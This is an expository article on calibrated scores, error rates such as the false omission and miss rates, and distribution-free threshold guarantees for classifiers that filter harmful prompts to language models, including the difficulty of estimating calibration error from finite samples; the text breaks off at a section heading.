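# Calibrated probabilities and distribution-free safety guarantees in classifiers used for deployment decisions

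## Classifier scores, decision thresholds and two kinds of assurance

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as harmful or harmless prompts, healthy or diseased tissue, and relevant or irrelevant documents. Most classifiers give each input a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the input is more likely to belong to the category of interest. The system's operator chooses a cut-off, called the threshold, that determines which action follows from a score. A hospital might release a scan without a radiologist's reading when the score for disease is low enough, and a company might send a question to a cheap language model when the score for difficulty is low enough. Nobody reviews the individual case, so safety depends on the score and the threshold.

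An operator can seek assurance about the score or the threshold. The score may be calibrated, which means that it matches observed frequencies, so that one in five of the inputs scoring 0.2 belongs to the category. The threshold may carry a statistical guarantee, which is a proof that the procedure for choosing it keeps some error rate below a stated limit. A system can have either kind of assurance without the other.

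### A filter that allows or blocks prompts

A filter in front of a language model checks each prompt for harm. The label Y is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is not, S is the score, and τ is the threshold. The filter allows the prompt when S < τ and blocks it when S ≥ τ. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns a value between 0 and 1 for each category of harm and leaves the policy to the developer. Its guide describes the value as the model's confidence that the content is present, but this does not guarantee that 80% of the prompts given a value of 0.8 contain such content.

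*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studies this set-up when no human reviewer is available. The filter must then allow or block every prompt, even when the score is uninformative, and it blocks doubtful prompts as the conservative choice. Allowing a harmful prompt is much more serious than blocking a harmless one. The first is the failure the filter exists to prevent, while the second makes the language model somewhat less useful. Blocking every prompt would avoid the more serious mistake but make the model useless. The operator therefore wants to allow as many prompts as possible while keeping some error rate within a limit, the risk budget α.

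"Some error rate" hides a choice. Suppose that a thousand prompts arrive and the filter treats them as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Harmful (Y = 1) | Harmless (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed (S < τ) | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Blocked (S ≥ τ) | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false omission rate is the share of allowed prompts that are harmful, P(Y = 1 | S < τ). Here it is 20 out of 800, or 2.5%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the filter allows, P(S < τ | Y = 1). Here it is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the filter blocks, which is 120 out of 900, or about 13%.

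The same twenty prompts thus give a false omission rate of 2.5% and a miss rate of 20%. The false omission rate measures how much of the traffic that passes the filter is harmful, while the miss rate measures how much of the harmful traffic gets through. If half of all prompts were harmful instead of a tenth, and the filter still caught 80% of the harmful ones and blocked 13% of the harmless ones, the miss rate would stay at 20% but the false omission rate would rise to about 19%. This matters for reading published results because test sets tend to contain far more harm than one would expect in ordinary traffic. In the four moderation and safety test sets of Messoudi and Mansar, between 44% and 67% of the examples are positive.

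Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for these rates. It is 86% in the table, but a filter that allowed everything would reach 90%. Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on balanced samples from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, with 54% accuracy, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B was 68% accurate, and its errors were mostly missed harmful items. It missed 54% of those and flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

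### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which the forecast was 60%, on 10% of the days for which it was 10%, and so on for every number the forecaster uses. For the filter, the condition is

E[Y | S] = S.

Since Y is either 0 or 1, the left side is the fraction of prompts with a given score that are harmful, and the equation requires this fraction to equal the score.

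Calibration is a property of groups of prompts with the same score, not of any single prompt. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that two calibrated forecasters can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and 30% because they group days differently. (This is Lunjia Hu, not the Yibo Hu who wrote *Safety-Flag*.) A prompt with a calibrated score of 0.03 therefore belongs to a group in which 3% of prompts are harmful. A better classifier might split that group and give the same prompt a score of 0.9.

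Scores in practice rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so one needs a measure of the gap. The most common is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = E | E[Y | S] − S |.

The population ECE is the absolute difference between the true frequency and the score at each value of the score, averaged over all prompts. Computing it requires knowing the true frequencies. Estimating it from a finite sample is a separate and harder problem.

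The table can serve as an example if its thousand prompts are the whole population and the filter returns only two scores, 0.1 for the 800 prompts it allows and 0.7 for the 200 it blocks. Of the prompts scored 0.1, 2.5% are harmful, a gap of 0.075. Of those scored 0.7, 40% are harmful, a gap of 0.3. The ECE weights these gaps by the share of prompts at each score, which gives 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12. Changing the score 0.1 to 0.025 and the score 0.7 to 0.4 reduces the ECE to zero, but with any threshold between the two new scores, the filter still allows and blocks the same prompts as before. Adjusting scores in this way after training is called recalibration.

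### Why a calibrated score can still be a poor one

The relabelling did not change the order of the prompts. The usual measure of how well a score orders them is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting one half. A perfect ordering has an AUC of 1 and random scores have 0.5. The two-score filter has an AUC of 0.83 both before and after recalibration. By contrast, a filter that gives every prompt the score 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, because one prompt in ten is harmful. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) observe in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this is true of any constant score equal to the overall frequency. But this filter's AUC is 0.5, and the operator can use it only to allow everything or block everything.

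A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, or be well calibrated and rank them poorly. On a data set of prompt injections (text that smuggles instructions into a model's input), Messoudi and Mansar found that the safety model Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.968 and an estimated ECE of 0.474. It separated attacks from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but its scores were nearly worthless as probabilities. A small open model, Kev-base, had an estimated ECE of only 0.051 when judging whether documents were relevant to StackOverflow queries, but its AUC of 0.599 was little better than chance. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends assessing ranking, calibration and clinical usefulness separately, and warns that miscalibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment.

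Calibration can affect decisions when the threshold is a number fixed in advance. Hu recalibrated the moderators by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted constant. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but no verdict changed, because the verdicts depended only on which side of 0.5 a score fell, and temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. It can move scores across other thresholds. With the smallest constant that Hu fitted, 2.7, a score of 0.05 becomes about 0.25, so a filter with its threshold fixed at 0.1 would allow that prompt before recalibration and block it afterwards.

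### What a guarantee has to specify

"This filter is 95% safe" guarantees nothing because it doesn't specify what the 95% refers to. A usable statement specifies the error rate it bounds, the level of the bound, what the probability is taken over, and the assumptions about the data. For example, the certificates that Messoudi and Mansar study state that, with probability at least 90% over the draw of the labelled sample on which the operator chose the threshold, the threshold's false omission rate is at most α, provided that the sample and the future prompts are independent draws from the same source.

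A threshold chosen from a labelled sample can carry a marginal or a high-probability guarantee on its error rate. Suppose a hundred operators run the same filter on the same kind of traffic, and each uses their own labelled sample to choose a threshold with an error limit of 5%. The samples differ by chance, so the thresholds and their true error rates differ too. A marginal guarantee bounds the average error rate, taken over both the samples and the new prompts, at 5%. Many operators may be somewhat above the limit as long as others are below it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the standard guarantee of conformal prediction in these terms. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a model's scores into sets of labels that contain the true label at a chosen rate. A high-probability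 guarantee applies to the individual operator's threshold, which meets the limit except with a chosen failure probability δ. If δ is 10%, one would expect at most about ten of the hundred operators to exceed 5%. Neither guarantee bounds the probability of error on a particular prompt.

The weakest assumption in common use is exchangeability, which means that reordering the data points does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. So do five hundred prompts picked at random, without replacement, from a log of ten thousand, although they are not quite independent because each pick removes a prompt from the log. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives a more general method, which is to average several distributions under each of which the data are independent. For example, if a coin toss selects one of two customers and all the prompts then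 come from that customer's traffic, the order of the prompts provides no information, but the first prompt provides some information about the second. A difference between earlier and later data breaks exchangeability, as when an operator labels prompts in March and a new way of disguising harmful requests spreads in April.

Exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantee of conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues require independent draws for the high-probability guarantee, because a merely exchangeable sample may not come to resemble the population as it grows.

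A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every distribution of the data, given only that the data are exchangeable or independent. The operator need not assume that scores follow a bell curve, that harm rises smoothly with the score, or that the classifier is any good. The guarantees of conformal prediction also hold at any sample size. However, the distribution must be the same when the operator collects the sample and when the filter is in use. A bound on errors also doesn't ensure that the output is useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that conformal guarantees hold even for scores that are random noise, but the output is then uninformative.

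### One word, two meanings

"Calibration" has two meanings in work on classifiers. In forecasting and machine learning, calibrating a classifier means making its scores match frequencies. In the conformal literature, the "calibration set" is the labelled data, kept out of training, that is used to choose a cut-off, and the "calibration step" is the choice itself. This step doesn't change the scores, so a badly calibrated classifier remains badly calibrated after it. Messoudi and Mansar add a footnote to prevent the confusion. MAPIE's *Calibration*, a documentation page for a Python library of conformal methods, uses the word "conformalization" for the step instead. Product documentation often leaves the meaning unclear. OpenAI tells developers that policies built on its moderation scores "may need recalibration over time" as the underlying model changes, which most likely means that they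 should reset their thresholds. It is clearest to reserve "calibration" for the match with frequencies and to call the labelled data for choosing a threshold the held-out sample.

### The two questions

Suppose a vendor says its scores are calibrated, and an operator who can tolerate 5% of allowed prompts being harmful sets the threshold at 0.05. Does calibration make that threshold safe, and judged by which error rate?

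The other question is whether a score known to be miscalibrated, like the one above with values 0.1 and 0.7, can have a safe threshold. In the invented table it can, since any cut-off between the two values keeps the false omission rate at 2.5%. But the table shows the whole population, and a real operator has perhaps a few hundred labelled prompts with which to find such a cut-off and show that it will hold on new prompts.

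## What a calibrated classifier guarantees about the inputs it lets through

Suppose an operator tolerates 5% harm among allowed prompts and therefore sets the threshold at 0.05, so that every allowed prompt scores below 0.05. If the classifier is exactly calibrated, its scores match frequencies, and fewer than 5% of the allowed prompts are harmful. Otherwise this conclusion can be wrong, by an amount that Messoudi and Mansar express in a short identity.

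### The mean score of the allowed prompts

Let m(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s) be the true frequency of harm among prompts with score s, so that calibration means m(s) = s, and let R(τ) be the false omission rate at threshold τ. Whether the filter allows a prompt depends only on its score, so one can take the frequency of harm at each score below τ and average these frequencies over the allowed prompts:

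R(τ) = P(Y = 1 | S < τ) = E[m(S) | S < τ].

Adding and subtracting the score inside the average gives the identity:

R(τ) = E[S | S < τ] + E[m(S) − S | S < τ].

The false omission rate is therefore the mean score of the allowed prompts plus their mean calibration gap. The gap is positive where the scores understate harm. For the two-score filter from the previous section, the mean score is 0.1 and the mean gap is −0.075, so the false omission rate is 0.025, or the 2.5% in the table.

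Under exact calibration the gap is zero everywhere, so the false omission rate R(τ) equals the mean score of the allowed prompts. Those scores are all below τ, so R(τ) < τ. This guarantee holds however badly the classifier ranks prompts, and the operator needs no labels to use it. It applies to the long-run rate over the population, so more than 5% of the 800 prompts allowed on a particular day may still be harmful by chance.

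The guarantee is also conservative, because the false omission rate equals the mean score of the allowed prompts, not the highest. Suppose a calibrated classifier's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.05, the allowed prompts have a mean score of 0.025, so the false omission rate is 2.5%, half the 5% budget. An operator who fully trusted the calibration could raise τ to 0.1 and allow twice as many prompts at a rate of 5%.

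The bound can hold without calibration. A classifier that overstates harm among low-scoring prompts is miscalibrated, but its false omission rate is lower than the mean score of the prompts it allows. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, as when a classifier understates harm at a score of 0.01 and overstates it at 0.04. The threshold is safe whenever the harm rate among the allowed prompts minus their mean score is no larger than the budget minus their mean score.

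### When calibration is only approximate

The ECE averages the absolute gap over all prompts, including the ones the filter blocks, while the identity needs the gap among the allowed prompts alone. In the worst case all the error lies below the threshold and understates harm. The allowed prompts then carry the whole of it, and dividing by their share of the traffic gives

R(τ) ≤ τ + ECE / P(S < τ).

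Messoudi and Mansar state a tighter version of the bound that counts only the calibration error below the threshold, but an operator who has only a single ECE doesn't know how much of the error lies there. With an ECE of 0.02, which most people would consider good, and a threshold of 0.05, the bound depends heavily on how many prompts the filter allows.

| Share of prompts allowed | Upper bound on the false omission rate |
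|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 2% | 105% |

At 2%, the bound is useless because it is at least 100%, which no rate can exceed. A small ECE gives the least protection to an operator who allows only the few prompts that look safest.

The bound is weak because very different classifiers can have the same ECE. For example, classifiers A and B might both give 10% of prompts a score of 0.02 and the other 90% a score of 0.5, but A is miscalibrated on the low-scoring prompts and B on the high-scoring ones.

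| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful among prompts scored 0.02 | 22% | 2% |
| Harmful among prompts scored 0.5 | 50% | 52.2% |
| ECE | 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.022 = 0.02 |
| Harmful among all prompts | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| False omission rate at τ = 0.05 | 22% | 2% |

The filter allows eleven times as many harmful prompts with A as with B. The two classifiers have the same distribution of scores, the same ECE and the same overall frequency of harm, so an operator could not use these figures to tell which was in use, but could use labels for the prompts below the threshold. Messoudi and Mansar attribute the failure of good ECE values to predict usable filters to this mismatch between global and local error. In their tests, filters with thresholds set equal to the budget exceeded the budget in 42% of the cases where they could measure the rate.

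In ordinary traffic, where harm is rare and most prompts score low, even a small ECE can be as large as the overall rate of harm. If the filter allows 98% of prompts, the bound is close to τ + ECE. But when only 1% of prompts are harmful, a filter that gives every prompt a score of 0 has an ECE of just 0.01, even though it detects no harmful prompts.

### The harmful prompts a calibrated filter allows

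Even exact calibration bounds only the false omission rate. Suppose again that 1% of prompts are harmful. A classifier that gives every prompt the score 0.01 is then perfectly calibrated. With the threshold at 0.05, the filter allows every prompt, so its false omission rate is 1%, well within the budget, but its miss rate is 100%.

The miss rate of a calibrated classifier follows from the same reasoning as before. The harmful prompts that the filter allows make up a share P(S < τ) × E[S | S < τ] of all traffic, and harmful prompts overall make up a share E[S], so

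miss rate = P(S < τ) × E[S | S < τ] / E[S].

The threshold limits only the middle factor. When the rate of harmful inputs is below the threshold, as it is here, a filter that allows every input satisfies the limit, so a guarantee on the false omission rate doesn't show that the filter blocks any harmful inputs.

A second calibrated classifier, run on the same traffic, gives 99% of prompts a score of 0.001 and 1% a score of 0.901. At the same threshold, its false omission rate is 0.1% and its miss rate is about 10%. Both classifiers are exactly calibrated and keep the false omission rate within the 5% budget. But out of 100,000 prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, the constant classifier lets through all 1,000 harmful prompts and the second lets through 99.

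### Prompts that share a score

Calibration constrains only the average risk of prompts that share a score, so the individual prompts can still differ in risk. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) states that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if there is some way of sorting inputs into groups such that it gives every input the average outcome of its group. Any grouping works, so one could group prompts by length, measure the frequency of harm at each length, and use it as the score. The result would be calibrated but almost certainly a poor filter. The coarsest grouping puts all prompts together and gives them the same score. The finest puts prompts together only if they are identical in everything the classifier can observe, which gives each prompt its true risk.

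Grouping loss is the loss that comes from giving the same score to inputs with different risks. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a calibrated model that gives some patients a 60% chance of cancer. Of these patients, 60% do have cancer, but they might consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. The score would then be off by 40 percentage points for each subgroup, despite being correct for the patients as a whole.

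Let Q = P(Y = 1 | X) be the true risk given everything in the input X. The mean squared error of a score then splits into three parts:

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − m(S))²] + E[(m(S) − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The calibration loss is the squared distance between the score and the frequency of the outcome among inputs with that score. The grouping loss is the squared distance between that frequency and an input's true risk. The rest of the squared error is irreducible, because the outcome is uncertain even when the true risk is known. Recalibration can remove the calibration loss but can't separate inputs that already share a score.

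*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar et al., 2026) gives a simple example in which a language model reports a confidence of 0.9 in every answer. 80% of its answers are correct, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 makes the confidence perfectly calibrated and lowers the mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss, because one could predict the failures exactly from the type of question.

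Suppose 3% of the prompts with a score of 0.03 are harmful, but a tenth of these prompts are in a language that was rare in the classifier's training data. In that language 21% of them are harmful, compared with 1% elsewhere. With the threshold at 0.05, the filter allows them all. The guarantee on the false omission rate still holds, because the identity involves only the average risk at each score. But the guarantee covers the allowed traffic as a whole, and a customer whose users write in that language would see a far higher rate. Whether a guarantee can hold for each such group separately is a different problem.

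Grouping loss harms a decision only when an input's score and its true risk fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a calibrated classifier whose scores differ from the true risk for every input but whose accuracy is still the best possible, because the score and the risk always fall on the same side. If all the prompts that score 0.03 had true risks between 1% and 4%, an operator with a 5% limit who knew each prompt's true risk would still allow every one of them. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, use this kind of analysis to identify when recalibration is enough and when a model needs further training.

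The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes Q, so the 2022 paper estimates a lower bound. The method takes the inputs in a narrow range of scores and uses half of them to find features that separate high-risk inputs from low-risk ones. It then uses the other half to measure how much the frequencies differ between the resulting regions. A correction removes differences due to chance and to combining nearby scores. The estimate omits variation inside each region, so the true loss can be larger.

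Perez-Lebel and colleagues used this method to examine 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. One of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, was strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others even after recalibration had made its average confidence correct. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the researchers found little or no grouping loss. They also tested a language model that sorted questions by topic, and found grouping loss on the five topics absent from its fine-tuning but found none on the five that were present.

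A lower bound near zero doesn't prove that the loss is absent, and the models date from 2022. Still, the pattern is to be expected, because a classifier has learned most of the distinctions that matter among familiar inputs but gives the same score to unfamiliar inputs it can't tell apart. The unfamiliar prompts a filter receives are likely to include new attacks.

### Calibration as evidence of knowledge

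A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little about individual cases, so statisticians and philosophers have debated whether calibration is evidence that a forecaster knows anything. The debate began long before language models had filters, and most of it used weather forecasters as the example.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability theory. Each day the forecaster announces a chance of rain for the next day and then sees what happens. Dawid's theorem covers any set of days selected by a rule that uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as all days with a forecast close to 30%. He proved that the forecaster must be certain that, if there are infinitely many such days, the frequency of rain on them will approach the average forecast for them. All coherent forecasters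 are therefore certain of their own long-run calibration, whatever they believe about the weather.

Dawid regarded this as a problem for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one admits the possibility, but a coherent one must give it probability zero. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. A coherent forecaster must see this as a long run of luck with a fair coin, and so has no reason to change their forecasts. Under the theory, a forecaster who sensibly corrects themselves in response to such a record is incoherent.

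Joseph Kadane replied, in a comment printed with the paper, that coherence is only internal consistency. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane also pointed out that no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) stresses the role of feedback. A coherent forecaster who never learns the outcomes expects to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events only if they consider the events independent. A filter usually gets no feedback on which of the prompts it allowed were harmful.

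Dawid saw no such dilemma for a statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people use it tentatively and modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. The claim that a classifier is calibrated is also empirical, so it should be held just as tentatively and checked. The next section covers how well a finite sample can check it.

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld argued that judging forecasters by calibration gives no reason in the long run to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, since each is sure of being well calibrated, and that in the short run it rewards hedging. For example, a forecaster might believe that the chance of rain is 90% tomorrow and 10% the day after, independently, and be judged by the average squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast.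 Honest forecasts give an expected penalty of 0.09. Announcing 50% on both days discards what the forecaster knows about each day, but it lowers the expected penalty to 0.045, because one rainy day out of two is the most likely result and matches the forecast perfectly.

### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

Hedging still requires knowing that it will rain on about half the days, but a forecaster who randomizes the forecasts can be calibrated without knowing even that.

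Oakes (1985) showed that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated on every process. For example, suppose it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Real weather doesn't react to forecasts, but people who write attacks on a filter do adapt to its verdicts.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can come arbitrarily close to calibration on every possible sequence of outcomes. The outcomes may depend on all earlier forecasts, though not on the random draw for the coming day. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, later gave a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature over a fixed number of days:

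1. The forecaster chooses each day from the values 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and loses an amount equal to the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies. Nature wants this loss to be large.
2. Suppose that Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomness in it. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain for each day and round it to the nearest allowed value. Over enough days the expected loss would be at most 1/k.
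3. The minimax theorem of game theory says that in a finite game of this type, the order of announcing random strategies makes no difference. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that keeps the expected loss at or below 1/k against anything Nature does.

The forecaster in the third step needs only the record of past forecasts and outcomes, not knowledge of meteorology, but its calibration error falls slowly. According to Gopalan and Hu, the original method's error after T days shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many days.

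This result undermines calibration as proof of expertise, but it doesn't weaken the bound on the false omission rate. Even if the scores come from an ignorant but calibrated forecaster, no more than about 5% of the prompts that score below 0.05 will be harmful in the long run. The forecaster's ignorance does make the filter less useful. If 10% of prompts are harmful and the forecaster can't tell which, its scores will tend to settle around 0.1, and a filter with a threshold of 0.05 will block nearly all prompts, including most of the harmless ones.

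Checking calibration on more subsets can expose a forecast that passes simpler checks, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the weather repeats a pattern of two dry days and two wet ones. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days, over the odd days and over the even days, but it fails a check on the days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then. However, Foster and Vohra's review cites a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a suitable random method can pass all the checks of this kind that a computer program could carry out, on every sequence of outcomes.

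Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to tests in general. A test here is any rule that uses a series of forecasts and outcomes to decide whether to reject the forecaster. A fair test should rarely reject someone who announces the true probabilities. Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the source of the data can pass any such test, whatever the outcomes. If the test passes the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, this forecaster can also pass with a probability of at least 95%. Sandroni's tests end after a finite number of days. Shmaya showed that such a forecaster can also pass any test of an infinite record that belongs to the very broad mathematical class of Borel functions.

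These theorems show what is possible in principle, under assumptions that favor the forecaster. The review describes a fast test by Fortnow and Vohra that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which nobody is known to be able to do. The theorems also assume that the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. A classifier whose scores are fixed before testing on fresh labelled prompts cannot adjust in this way, but it can be calibrated without knowledge by much simpler means, such as the constant score.

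### Calibration joined to sharpness

The usual reply is that calibration was never meant to be the only standard. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they differ in sharpness, the degree to which forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. A measure that accounts for sharpness can distinguish them.

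The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is such a measure. It is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. The score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is 0 for both forecasters. The refinement part is the average variance of the outcomes among days with the same forecast, and it combines the grouping loss and the irreducible loss discussed above. A third forecaster who alternates between 90% and 10% is slightly miscalibrated but has a Brier score of 0.01, far better than the second forecaster, whose constant 50% is calibrated.

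The Brier score is also proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It removes the reward for hedging in the two-day example, because honest forecasts of 90% and 10% have an expected score of 0.09, while forecasting 50% on both days gives a worse score of 0.25.

A good proper score is harder to obtain without information about the prompts. If prompts are independent and 1% are harmful, a score that uses no information about the prompt has an expected Brier score of at least 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which a constant score of 0.01 attains. The better of the two calibrated classifiers on that traffic, with scores of 0.001 and 0.901, reaches about 0.0019. Hedging or randomising could not achieve this in expectation without information that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. A raw Brier score therefore needs a comparison, since 0.0099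 looks excellent but can be achieved here without any information about individual prompts.

Foster and Vohra point out in their review that a proper score can't show whether a forecaster knows everything knowable, because the best attainable score depends on the irreducible randomness of the outcomes, which nobody knows in advance. Proper scores work better for comparing forecasters. The review also describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks whether each of several forecasters is calibrated on the days picked out by the others' forecasts. An ignorant forecaster isn't guaranteed to pass this test alongside an informed one. In the example of alternating rain, the forecast of 50% fails on the days when the other forecaster predicts 100%. The same test can reveal what a filter misses when two filters are scored on the same labelled prompts, but only if at least one of them has learned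 a distinction that the other lacks.

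## What a finite sample can show about calibration

To check a classifier's calibration, an operator has to estimate the true frequency of harm at each score from a sample of scored and labeled prompts. If the classifier returns only two scores, the operator can estimate both frequencies by counting. But most classifiers return scores with many decimal places, so nearly every prompt in the sample has a unique score. A single prompt with a score of 0.0317 is either harmful or harmless, and its label is little evidence of whether 3.17% of such prompts are harmful.

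### The binned estimate

The usual solution is to pool prompts with similar scores. The binned ECE takes four steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, known as bins, and sort the prompts into them by score.
2. Compute the mean score and the share of harmful prompts in each bin.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average these differences over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of prompts.

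With n prompts in total, n_b of them in bin b, a mean score s̄_b and a harmful share ȳ_b, the estimate is

binned ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | ȳ_b − s̄_b |.

The following example uses invented counts for 1,000 prompts in three bins of equal width. The fourth column is the number of prompts times the mean score, which is the number of harmful prompts we would expect if the scores were calibrated.

| Scores | Prompts | Mean score | Harmful, expected | Harmful, observed | Difference |
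|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 700 | 0.04 | 28 | 42 | +14 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 100 | 0.85 | 85 | 70 | −15 |

The absolute differences add up to 39 prompts out of 1,000, so the binned ECE is 0.039. Merging the first two bins lowers it to 0.019, because one has 14 more harmful prompts than predicted and the other has 10 fewer, which mostly cancel. With a single bin it is 0.011. All three values come from the same classifier and data, so a reported ECE is hard to interpret without the number of bins.

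The position of the bins matters too. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice, and the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still presents binned ECE as the measure that publications usually report. The main alternative is equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of prompts. The difference is large for a filter, because most ordinary prompts get low scores. The lowest of 15 equal-width bins runs from 0 to about 0.067, so it would include a threshold of 0.05 and might hold nine-tenths of the traffic.

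### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose that half the prompts in that lowest bin score 0.01 and half score 0.06, but 6% of the first half are harmful and only 1% of the second. The mean score is 0.035 and 3.5% of the prompts are harmful, so the bin adds nothing to the binned ECE, even though every score in it is off by 5 percentage points. A filter that blocks prompts scoring above 0.05 would block the safer half and allow the riskier half.

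Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning can hide error in this way but never adds any, as long as the bins' true averages are known. They also proved that for any choice of bins and any continuous one-to-one score, some distribution of data makes the binned error zero while the true error is at least 0.49.

Their experiment on ImageNet photographs shows a milder version in a real network. They recalibrated an image classifier with 20,000 labelled photographs, used 5,000 more to place equal-mass bins, and measured its calibration error on the remaining 25,000 as a root mean square rather than an average absolute gap. With 15 bins, the error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large, and it could be higher still because even the finest bins give only a lower bound.

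An average can also hide rare but extreme errors. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, proved that the binned ECE of N predictions can be below 1/N however dangerous the overconfidence. For example, a filter might give one harmful prompt among 10,000 a one-in-a-million probability of being harmful. That prompt can add at most 0.0001 to the ECE. The paper's alternative measure divides each wrong prediction by the chance of error that the classifier gave it, then averages over all predictions. The result should be about 1 for a calibrated classifier, but this prompt alone contributes 100, because one would expect such a mistake from a calibrated classifier only in a sample 100 times as large. The measure is therefore also sensitive to a single mislabelled example.

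### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Small samples distort the estimate in the opposite direction, upward. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and each of 15 bins holds 100 prompts with true rates of harm near one half. The observed share of harmful prompts in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 0.05, and its average absolute distance from the true rate is about 0.8 times that, or 0.04. Because the binned ECE averages absolute differences, chance excesses in some bins don't offset shortfalls in others. The expected binned ECE is therefore about 0.04, although the true ECE is zero.

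This noise floor depends on the scores as well as the sample size. With true rates near 2% instead of one half, the same bins have a floor of about 0.011. With rates near one half, splitting the 1,500 prompts into 30 bins instead of 15 raises the floor to about 0.056. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) derives the floor from the binomial distribution in this way, and stresses that it differs between models tested on the same number of cases, because their predictions fall into the bins differently.

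Using more bins hides less error but adds more noise. To measure the net effect, Roelofs and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the scores and accuracies of ten image classifiers, drew synthetic samples from these curves, and compared the binned estimate with the true calibration error, which they knew from the curves. Equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so the estimate is least reliable for the classifiers an operator would most like to approve.

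In the same simulations, reliably detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 labelled examples. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably. An operator with a budget of 5% and a few hundred labelled prompts therefore can't use the ECE to tell an adequate classifier from a dangerous one.

### Correcting for the noise

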